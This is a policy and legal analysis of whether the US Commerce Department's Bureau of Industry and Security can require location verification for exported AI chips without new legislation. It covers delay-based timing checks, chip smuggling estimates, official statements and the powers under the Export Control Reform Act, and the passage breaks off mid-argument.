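# Can the US executive branch require location verification for AI chips without a new law?

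## How AI chip exports are licensed and how a chip's location can be checked

Advanced AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted their sale abroad, mainly to keep them out of China. Location verification is any method of confirming that an exported chip is still in the place, or at least the country, where the exporter said it would be.

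Suppose a server full of AI chips is lawfully exported to a data center near Kuala Lumpur. A year later, the buyer may still be running it there, or may have sold it to a broker who flew it to Shenzhen. The export paperwork is the same in both cases. Can the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports with both civilian and military uses, require someone to prove that the server has not moved? A bill called the Chip Security Act would make the department require such proof, but Congress has not passed it, so BIS would have to rely on the powers it already has.

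### When a chip needs a license

BIS regulates exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR include a list of controlled goods, each with a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, defined by their computing performance. Entry 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them, so the chips are still controlled after they are installed.

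The rules cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the chip stays in the same building. The server's trip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen is a reexport, so it needs a BIS license even if both the seller and the buyer are foreign. US agencies summarize this as "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

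Whether a shipment or other transfer needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, applies all four criteria. It requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion, meaning movement to a place, user or use that BIS has not authorized. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restores earlier license requirements for three groups of countries, which include China. The requirement for the five countries does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports.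 A separate requirement, based on use, applies to data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

So our server may have gone to Malaysia with or without a license, depending on who owns the data center. Some chips can also be approved for export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of certain chips bound for China and Macau.

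Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are not liable for what a distributor's customers do later, unless Nvidia or the server maker has "knowledge" that a reseller means to divert the goods. Warning signs in a transaction oblige the seller to inquire, and the seller may not deliberately avoid learning the truth. The foreign reseller is also liable. BIS can fine it and the Justice Department can seek extradition, but only after someone discovers the reexport.

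### How many chips go missing

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The range is wide, and its order of magnitude is more reliable than its midpoint, because the researchers had to estimate how much diversion goes undetected. They counted the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then scaled up for undetected cases. Their middle guess was that a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. They made a second estimate from the Chinese side of the trade, multiplying the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each handles,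 and combined the two.

Much of the evidence comes from one case. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, on charges that he ran a $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. By Epoch AI's figures, the publicly alleged cases alone total about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of the known diversion as "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has at home. Some of the allegations may fail, but most would have to fail for Nvidia's description to be accurate.

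### Inspections, declarations and software reports

The oldest way to check a chip's location is to visit the data center. An inspector reads serial numbers off a random sample of chips and compares them with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive and intrusive, and would reserve it for risky shipments. Inspection also depends on records that BIS often lacks. The agency knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, but its general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep a current inventory.

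Inspectors can also be fooled. According to the Supermicro indictment, the defendants filled a facility with dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the identity of everyone present against names submitted beforehand and confirming that the machines work.

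Even an honest visit that finds many of a company's chips may not show that all of them are there. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, was suspected in 2025 of passing chips to China. Nvidia replied that it had visited the company's sites repeatedly and that the chips "are where they are supposed to be", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). But according to press reports that Epoch AI drew on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia's own catalog of the sites listed about 86,000. Megaspeed disputes the reports.

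One cheaper variant is a live video tour in which an auditor asks staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, though AI-generated video has made this less convincing. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to the nearest US embassy. Removing chips would not be unusual for data centers, which already pull out faulty ones routinely, and the short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time.

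An owner attestation, which is a signed statement that the chips are where they should be, is simpler still and costs almost nothing. Its value depends on who signs it, since a large American cloud company has far more to lose from a false statement than a new shell company does.

Software can also report a chip's location by sending the manufacturer the chip's serial number and a position based on GPS or an internet address. But that position depends on the chip's surroundings, which the owner controls. In April 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* noted that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal and that satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data center. It favored measuring how long a chip takes to respond instead.

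### Timing a signed reply

In a delay-based check, a trusted server (called a landmark) at a known address sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the new number stops the owner from reusing an old response. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signed response.

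No signal in optical fiber travels faster than about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark cannot be more than

*d* ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × *t*

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds at most 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance from the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

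The chip may not be in Malaysia, because the circle also covers much of Sumatra. But for export control, it is often enough to know that the chip is not in China, and the method shows that with a comfortable margin. Cable detours and the time the chip takes to compute its signature delay the reply, which can only make the circle larger. Even if the signal traveled by radio at the full speed of light, a 10-millisecond round trip would put the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server.

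Suppose instead that the reply takes 40 milliseconds. The circle grows to 4,000 kilometers, and both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen lie inside it. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection or with a delay its owner added on purpose. The measurement fits all three equally well. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a host can always make a reply slower but cannot make it faster than physics allows.

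A single fast reply is enough to show that a chip is where its owner says it is, but the check is a poor way for a government to catch a chip in the wrong place. A long run of slow replies, or silence, doesn't by itself prove that the chip is elsewhere, though it gives BIS a good reason to send an inspector. Any rule built on this method would therefore have to require the owner or exporter to produce the fast reply.

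With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look at where they overlap. Alpay and Alpay tried this on rented chips and found that precision depended heavily on having landmarks close by. In one run with 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, which ruled out Singapore and New York for a machine in Sofia, but not Reykjavik. Another run used 168 landmarks, one of them close enough to get an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, and placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed site. The method placed an older chip, which had no landmark that close, within 270 kilometers. This suggests that a few well-placed servers around Singapore and Kuala Lumpur would work better for Malaysia than a thin global network.

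### Objections to the timing method

Critics' first objection is that location checks can be spoofed. An adversary can slow a reply down, but can also speed it up by leasing "dark fiber", private cable that avoids the ordinary internet's congestion and detours. This defeats a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one who uses the physical limit, as in the Singapore example, because signals in dark fiber obey the same limit. However, using the physical limit gives a larger circle within which the chip could be. An adversary taking over a landmark is more serious, because the landmark times the reply. Alpay and Alpay had to discard one reading that was physically impossible for the landmark's registered location, and they could spot it only because so many other readings disagreed with it.

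A smuggler might try to defeat a location check with a relay, a small device left in Malaysia to answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. If the device only forwards the question, the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back, and the delay exposes the relay. To avoid that delay, the device must sign the answer itself, which it can do only if the smuggler has extracted the chip's secret key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that this might be possible. The security features Nvidia uses to protect such keys are not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone holding the chip, and laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract them. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would presumably have to repeat the work for every chip, which makes a state more likely than a broker to attempt the attack.

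Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that affect how it runs a test program. On 24 Nvidia H200s, they picked out the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time when they used the better of two runs. The method is promising but a long way from use, because each run took about 2.9 seconds and the timing check has to detect differences of milliseconds. A 1 percent variation in run time would be 29 milliseconds, which is more than the minimum round-trip time for a signal between Singapore and Shenzhen.

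The method also doesn't work while a chip is crated for shipping, so it can't detect diversion between the port and the data center. A chip cut off from the internet needs an inspection or an attestation instead.

Some critics worry more about harm to honest buyers than about evasion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that hackers could exploit a tracking mechanism to locate sensitive American systems or even disable them. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a timing check needs only a software update, uses channels that chips already have for proving their configuration, and cannot read a customer's data or switch anything off. This is a strong reply to the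 Clipper comparison and to fears of a kill switch, which is a different feature, but it does less to address two narrower concerns: any new software that connects to outside servers gives hackers another target, and a database of chip locations is worth stealing.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A machine in Singapore may be serving an American cloud company or a Chinese shell company training its own model. Someone can therefore break the rules on end users and end use without moving the chip, and a location check won't detect it.

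### Testing at scale, and what Nvidia told Rep. Foster

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" and "untested" are mostly fair. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia H100s, and Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet is tracking its own property, and nobody has published a trial on thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects that companies cannot refuse to deploy the technology and then complain that nobody has deployed it. Cost looks like a minor obstacle, since Avellar and Grunewald cite less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to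 $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

Nvidia has built something close to location verification, which makes it harder to argue that such verification is infeasible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers can use to monitor their chips. It mainly tracks performance, but the delay in communication between servers also roughly indicates where a chip is (Szkutak, 2025, *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether the tool could help stop smuggling.

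Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, former physicist and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia was more candid in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he raised technical safeguards with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). This account rests on Foster's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass. He says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Still, his claim is plausible, because Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that sending limited data on a chip's location was technically feasible, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

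Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tracking voluntarily. Fleet Intelligence in its present form would not track chips that a buyer plans to resell to China, because the buyer can decline to install it.

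## What the White House and the Commerce Department have said and done

The Trump administration proposed exploring location verification in July 2025. Officials have since spoken favorably of the idea, but rarely and in general terms. Commerce Department leaders have mostly asked Congress for more agents to address chip smuggling. In November 2026, a public dispute began over whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held up action against suspected smugglers.

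### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a wide-ranging list of recommendations to federal agencies. In a short passage on enforcing export controls, it recommends that the Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" (text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The purpose is to ensure that chips are not in "countries of concern". The plan also recommends that Commerce work with intelligence agencies to find out where chips are being diverted, and check more often on buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS has no officer.

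The timing method suits the stated purpose because it can easily show that a chip is not in China. The word "existing" implies that the White House thought some chips could be checked without a redesign.

The three agencies could satisfy the instruction to "explore" location verification with a few meetings. The White House set no deadline, did not call for a rule and named no legal basis for one. Elsewhere in the plan, it did recommend mandates. It told Commerce to "develop new export controls" on components of chipmaking machines. It also wanted the government to require federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen their customers, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The drafters may have left out a mandate for chip location because they doubted the technology or wanted to hear from Nvidia first, so the omission doesn't show that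 they thought Commerce lacked the power.

The plan has no legal force outside the government, so a company that exports chips without any location check breaks no law by ignoring it. AGORA labels the plan "enacted", which could mislead readers, since Congress never voted on it and BIS never issued it as a regulation. The plan's force is political, because agencies learn from it what the president wants, and the president can replace a commerce secretary who doesn't carry it out. BIS could cite the plan as a policy reason for a location verification rule, but the authority for the rule would have to come from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), because a White House plan can't give BIS a power that Congress has withheld.

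### Kratsios's remarks and the hidden trackers

Two weeks later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy and helped write the plan, told Bloomberg Television that officials were talking about "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves" to track them better, according to The Star's *US explores better location trackers for AI chips, official says* (2025). US officials had not yet spoken directly with Nvidia or AMD about the idea, according to Digital Watch's *The US considers chip tracking to prevent smuggling to China*.

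Kratsios clearly liked the idea but was vaguer about its feasibility. He assumed that engineers could improve tracking somehow, but the administration had apparently not chosen between software and hardware. The choice matters a great deal because a hardware change helps only with chips not yet made, while a software update could also reach many of the chips already abroad.

In the week before Kratsios spoke, when no tracking requirement was in place, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over American location-tracking efforts and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. China's opposition is a real commercial cost for chips that the United States wants to sell there, but it is a weaker argument against tracking chips that China is not supposed to have.

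Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. Some of the trackers were in the packaging and some were inside the servers.

Hidden trackers help investigators build a case, but they are a poor substitute for location verification. Agents have to choose which shipments to track before they leave, and a smuggler who finds a tracker can throw it away or send it somewhere that raises no suspicion. Their use also reveals little about what BIS may require of companies, because hiding a tracker places no duty on the exporter, while a location verification rule would place one on every exporter it covered.

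### Two letters from Senator Cotton

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who sponsors the Chip Security Act in the Senate, has pressed Commerce to act on the plan's recommendation. In an October 2025 letter, he asked Lutnick to try out the technology in Malaysia, which he called a high-risk transshipment point. He suggested that Commerce work with "all willing industry partners" on anti-diversion software for chips going there (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Shipments of chips with such features might then get priority at customs.

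This would have been an easy way to start. Participation would have been voluntary, so Commerce would have needed little or no new legal authority, and Malaysian officials were already cracking down on diversion themselves. A trial with willing partners would have been useful for learning whether location checks work on honest buyers' chips at scale. But smugglers would not have volunteered, so it would not have shown how well the checks resist cheating.

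Five months later, Cotton wanted a requirement. After prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, he and Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, wrote to Lutnick again. They conceded that no tool is foolproof but asked Commerce to begin "requiring technical anti-diversion solutions for advanced chips" while Congress considered the bill, according to the text from Senator Cotton's office (2026). They presumably believe that Commerce can already do this, but they did not say which part of ECRA would allow it.

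The letter also suggests that Commerce had done little with the plan's recommendation in eight months. Huizenga was well placed to know, because he chairs the House subcommittee that held a hearing on export enforcement in February. In June, Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that the plan's export control policies "haven't yet been realized". He was talking mainly about chip sales to China, chipmaking equipment and allies. But he also urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which suggests he did not expect Commerce to require location checks on its own.

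### More agents instead

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has said that the smuggling it catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg", which Cotton and Huizenga quoted to Lutnick. But the department's main response has been to hire more staff. In April 2026, Lutnick told a House appropriations subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Commerce wanted nearly $152 million for 290 more agents and 23 support specialists.

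Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" (*FY27 BIS Budget*). The request he was defending would raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its staff from 299 positions to 669, and the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. A further $11.7 million would pay for 38 positions, including engineers, to help with technical assessments and licensing decisions.

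More officers abroad would help a lot with the plan's recommendation on checking buyers, though they would not directly advance location verification, which Kessler left out of his prepared testimony. They would mean more inspections, and an inspector can notice things that a timing check cannot detect, such as who is using the machines. But 65 officials would have to cover every kind of controlled export, not only chips, and as Kessler wrote when he was a nominee, "BIS regulates virtually every industry."

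Location checks could help those officers choose which data centers to visit, but could also overwhelm them with leads. Kessler said his staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle. Every chip that responded slowly or not at all would add another lead, so it would help to require exporters to follow up on those chips before reporting them to BIS.

Lutnick's claim that agents pay for themselves has some support. David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, told Congress in February that his unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). But those sums are weak evidence that enforcement against chip smugglers would pay for itself. The biggest recent settlements that he and Kessler cited were $252 million from Applied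 Materials, over chipmaking equipment, and $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, over design software. Both are large American companies that can pay, while a shell company in Southeast Asia may have nothing left to collect by the time BIS finds it.

### Does Commerce think it needs a new law?

No senior Commerce official appears to have said publicly whether BIS could require location verification under existing law. The closest statements are nominees' general answers in 2025 to written questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee.

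She asked whether BIS needed any statutory powers it lacked. Heid (2025), a nominee for assistant secretary, answered that ECRA provides "strong authorities to fulfill our mandate", and that he would work with Congress to strengthen them where needed. Kessler promised only to review whether the agency's powers were adequate. Neither was talking about location verification, and a statute can give an agency strong powers in general without including a particular one, so their answers are weak evidence about whether BIS can require it.

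Warren got a little closer to an answer when she asked Peters whether he agreed that the United States should impose robust safeguards to stop Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from passing chips to China. Peters (2025) replied that ECRA already prohibits such diversion, and that her question about safeguards concerned rulemaking, which a different office of BIS handles. His reply suggests he thought BIS could impose safeguards by rule, but he was explaining who does what at the agency, so it would be a stretch to treat it as a legal opinion.

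Once in office, Peters did ask Congress to change ECRA, but his complaint was about fines. The maximum is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He compared this with roughly $1.2 million per transaction under the law on arms exports. (For a sale worth more than about $600,000, the ECRA maximum is already above that figure, so the comparison matters mostly for small deals.)

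In his prepared statement to Congress, Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, said the agency needed more money and tougher penalties. He did not mention the power to require location checks, which may suggest that BIS thinks it already has that power. But he would also have had little reason to mention it if BIS had no plans to use it.

Kessler's reservation about location verification, if he has one, may concern the burden on companies. He wrote as a nominee that export controls should not be "unnecessarily broad or unduly burden American innovators". The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced, set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. Kessler also had concerns about that rule and wanted something more effective and less burdensome. A timing check ought to meet that standard fairly well because it would be cheap to run, and it would do much better than a requirement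 to redesign every chip.

### The dispute over Lutnick

The dispute in late 2026 was about whether Commerce was using the powers it undoubtedly has. One is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and other parties that need a license to receive American goods. By mid-July the list had not changed in eight months, according to Legis1 (2026), and both Republicans and Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee pressed Kessler about it. A month earlier, Feith had complained that Commerce had apparently added no one to the list over chip smuggling in Southeast Asia, even after the Supermicro indictment.

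On November 11, Axios reported that Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Trump had authorized the crackdown on November 5, for the third time that year, according to Reuters' summary in BNN Bloomberg's *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026). In the Situation Room that day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick over the Commerce Department's resistance to implementing export controls. Lutnick seemed to agree, but said he had to check with Trump. Axios attributed all this to unnamed "high-level sources", who may well have taken sides in the dispute. Neither the White House nor Lutnick's spokesperson immediately responded to Reuters.

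The other main allegations come from inside Commerce. On November 16, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), reported that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce." According to the same passages, Commerce's investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

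The CBS account is easier to check than the Axios one, because investigations leave records at both agencies. Some cases did go forward. In February Peters pointed to recent arrests and indictments over AI chips in Texas and Florida, and Kessler later said that BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment in a multi-billion-dollar server scheme. Both statements are compatible with the CBS report, since a case that moved to the FBI could still end in an indictment.

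The administration has publicly defended both Lutnick and its enforcement record. A White House official said on December 7 that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary", according to *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). Kessler had argued in July, before these allegations appeared, that enforcement was stronger than ever. He said that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that the remaining problem was a shortage of staff.

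Trade policy toward China is another possible explanation, and it has little to do with Lutnick personally. In 2025 the administration suspended for one year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. Feith says it did so after Beijing threatened retaliation. Legis1 ties the suspension to a trade agreement with China and says critics in both parties saw the freeze on new listings as a sign that diplomacy had taken priority. Trade policy could explain the freeze, and a lack of staff could explain slow investigations, but neither readily explains why investigators would take their cases to another agency.

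Senators of both parties are questioning the Commerce Department. Warren used a statutory power in July to demand information about enforcement, as the Senate Banking Committee announced in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) quotes Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, as writing that America cannot keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls". Cotton said in December that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department.

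Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10 and then backed out. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called this "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to testify. Scott also ordered that documents on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro be preserved, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Lutnick then accepted a new date, December 17, which Mollman notes is only weeks before Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress.

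Lawmakers particularly want to know why Commerce took so long to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Location verification would have helped. If the chips reportedly missing from Nvidia's catalog of the company's sites had been able to respond to a timing check, Commerce could have learned within days whether Megaspeed could show that they were still in Southeast Asia. Commerce would still have had to decide how to act on the result.

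### Who directs chip policy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access to chips on November 15, 2026, four days after the Axios story. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" because US agencies now use that term in place of "AI". In the release, BIS credited two bodies outside Commerce, the National Security Council and the Treasury, with ordering the rule and writing it.

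Agencies do not normally announce that someone else wrote their rules, and BIS did not explain why it did. Its leaders may have wanted to distance themselves from the rule, or the White House may have wanted the credit to go elsewhere. Whatever the reason, officials outside Commerce can evidently draft a chip export rule and have BIS issue it.

That makes Commerce's silence on location verification less of an obstacle. The White House assigned the National Security Council to help explore the idea, and the council could draft a rule even if Lutnick's department showed no interest. But BIS would still have to run the system once the rule was in force. Its staff would receive the location reports, decide which missing chips to pursue and open the investigations. The former officials say this work stalled in 2025.

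## What powers the Export Control Reform Act gives

ECRA, which Congress passed in August 2018, does not mention location verification, so anyone drafting a rule to require it would have to cite the act's general language on licenses, compliance and information. That language is broad, but whether it authorizes a rule depends on whether BIS asks for proof of where a chip is, the use of a function the chip already has, or a newly designed chip.

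### What Congress wanted the powers for

The Act's statement of policy, in section 4811 of the U.S. Code, allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" to stop exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, or to significantly further American foreign policy. The government must first fully consider the effect on the American economy.

Paragraph 9 is the most helpful passage for location verification. It states that enforcement requires "robust capabilities in monitoring, intelligence, and investigation", along with the ability to stop unapproved transfers quickly, which BIS can do only if it knows about them.

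A chipmaker challenging a rule would quote paragraphs 3, 6 and 11. Under paragraph 3, the competitiveness of American companies is a matter of national security, and the government must keep checking that its controls don't damage it. Paragraph 6 states that controls the United States applies alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere, and that such controls should be limited to protecting specific American interests. Under paragraph 11, the government may use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the list.

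Read literally, paragraph 11 would rule out almost any export control, since few controls both restrict sales and make American companies more competitive. BIS could reasonably answer that location checks would let it approve sales it might otherwise refuse. That argument works for Malaysia but is much less convincing for Germany, where most buyers of advanced chips don't need a license anyway.

### The powers themselves

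The main grant of power is section 4812 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*. It directs the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners, and to enforce those controls through means that include "requirements for compliance". It also gives the president a separate power over Americans' activities, rather than their shipments, but only for a short list of subjects such as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign intelligence services. Chip design is not on that list, so BIS has to regulate Nvidia through its exports.

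The detailed powers are in section 4813 of the U.S. Code, which gives the commerce secretary sixteen tasks. Six of them matter most here.

| Paragraph of section 4813(a) | Operative words | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| (5)(A) | "imposing conditions or restrictions" on Americans and foreigners with respect to licenses | Make proof of location a term of a license |
| (7) | "require measures for compliance with the export controls" | Require location checks by general rule |
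| (8) | "require and obtain such information" as is necessary | Demand location reports |
| (9) | "require, to the extent feasible, identification of items" | Require serial numbers, and perhaps signed replies |
| (11) | "monitor shipments and other means of transfer" | Let BIS do its own tracking |
| (16) | "undertake any other action as is necessary" that no other law prohibits | Fill gaps |

Paragraph 9 supports a location verification requirement less than its wording suggests. A chip that signs a random number does identify itself, but Congress more likely meant labels and paperwork that show a customs officer which goods are controlled. Paragraph 11 concerns the government's own actions and covers goods in transit. The requirement would therefore have to rest mainly on paragraphs 5, 7 and 8.

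Section 4815 directs Commerce to set up a procedure to "license or otherwise authorize" exports, and to decide applications quickly. Congress suggested 30 days as the general goal. BIS would struggle to meet that goal if it had to test a new tracking system for every shipment, but it could approve a method once and let many exporters use it.

Section 4817, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies", adds little to Commerce's power to require location verification. According to the U.S. Code, it excludes technologies that the law already classes as critical, which include goods BIS controls for regional stability. BIS controls advanced AI chips on that ground. The section also requires public comment, and it doesn't oblige Commerce to require licenses for ordinary sales of finished products.

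The enforcement powers are more useful. Under section 4820 of the U.S. Code (*Enforcement*), Commerce may obtain "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the act and conduct "post-shipment verifications", which are checks on goods after they have left the country. Section 4819 (*Penalties*) makes it unlawful to break a license condition, ignore a reporting requirement or lie to Commerce about an export. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

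### The argument that BIS already has the power

BIS can prohibit the export of an advanced chip to a Malaysian company altogether. A buyer who gets the chip with conditions attached is better off than one who gets nothing. It would therefore be odd if BIS could refuse the export but could not approve it on the condition that the buyer show every month that the chip is still in Malaysia.

Lawyers call this reasoning "the greater includes the lesser". On its own, it would justify conditions that BIS cannot impose, such as requiring Nvidia to paint its headquarters green before approving a sale. Congress also barred BIS from charging a fee for a license, so the power to refuse a license does not let BIS demand whatever it wants in return for granting one. A condition needs some connection to the reason for the control.

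The Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose conditions on foreigners as well as Americans (paragraph 5), so BIS can put a duty on a data center near Kuala Lumpur as well as on the company that shipped the server there. The act also lets BIS require compliance measures that aren't tied to a particular license (paragraph 7) and demand information from people who never applied for a license (paragraph 8).

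A location check also serves the act's purpose, because it provides evidence directly relevant to a control on where goods go. Moving the server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen requires a license, and a fast reply from the server to a landmark computer in Singapore is direct evidence that nobody has moved it there.

BIS has recently made comparable demands. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export and confirm that they don't exceed the permitted performance. The rule's text in the Federal Register also makes the buyer responsible for screening customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. The screening duty falls on a foreign company and continues after the chips arrive, as a duty to prove their location would.

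The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examined the wider arrangement for these sales. It raised serious doubts about the 25 percent tariff that accompanies them, but none about BIS's power to require the testing. This is only mild support for that power, because the tariff was the more obvious target for criticism.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, also gave a practical rather than a legal reason for not mandating location verification. He told reporters in March 2024 that "you'd have to show that it's workable" before trying to mandate it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). He may not have considered the legal question, since an agency has little reason to ask its lawyers about a mandate that its engineers think won't work.

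### The argument that it doesn't

An opponent of a location verification requirement would first point out that ECRA has no provision on how companies must design their products, and none that plainly allows continuous monitoring of goods abroad. The closest is in section 4814 (*Administration of export controls* in the U.S. Code), which mentions "policies and procedures for the end-use monitoring of exports". But that section describes which officials advise the president and approve procedures, and it places no duties on companies. Congress probably understood post-shipment verifications as in-person checks by an officer, rather than automated hourly exchanges between a chip and a server.

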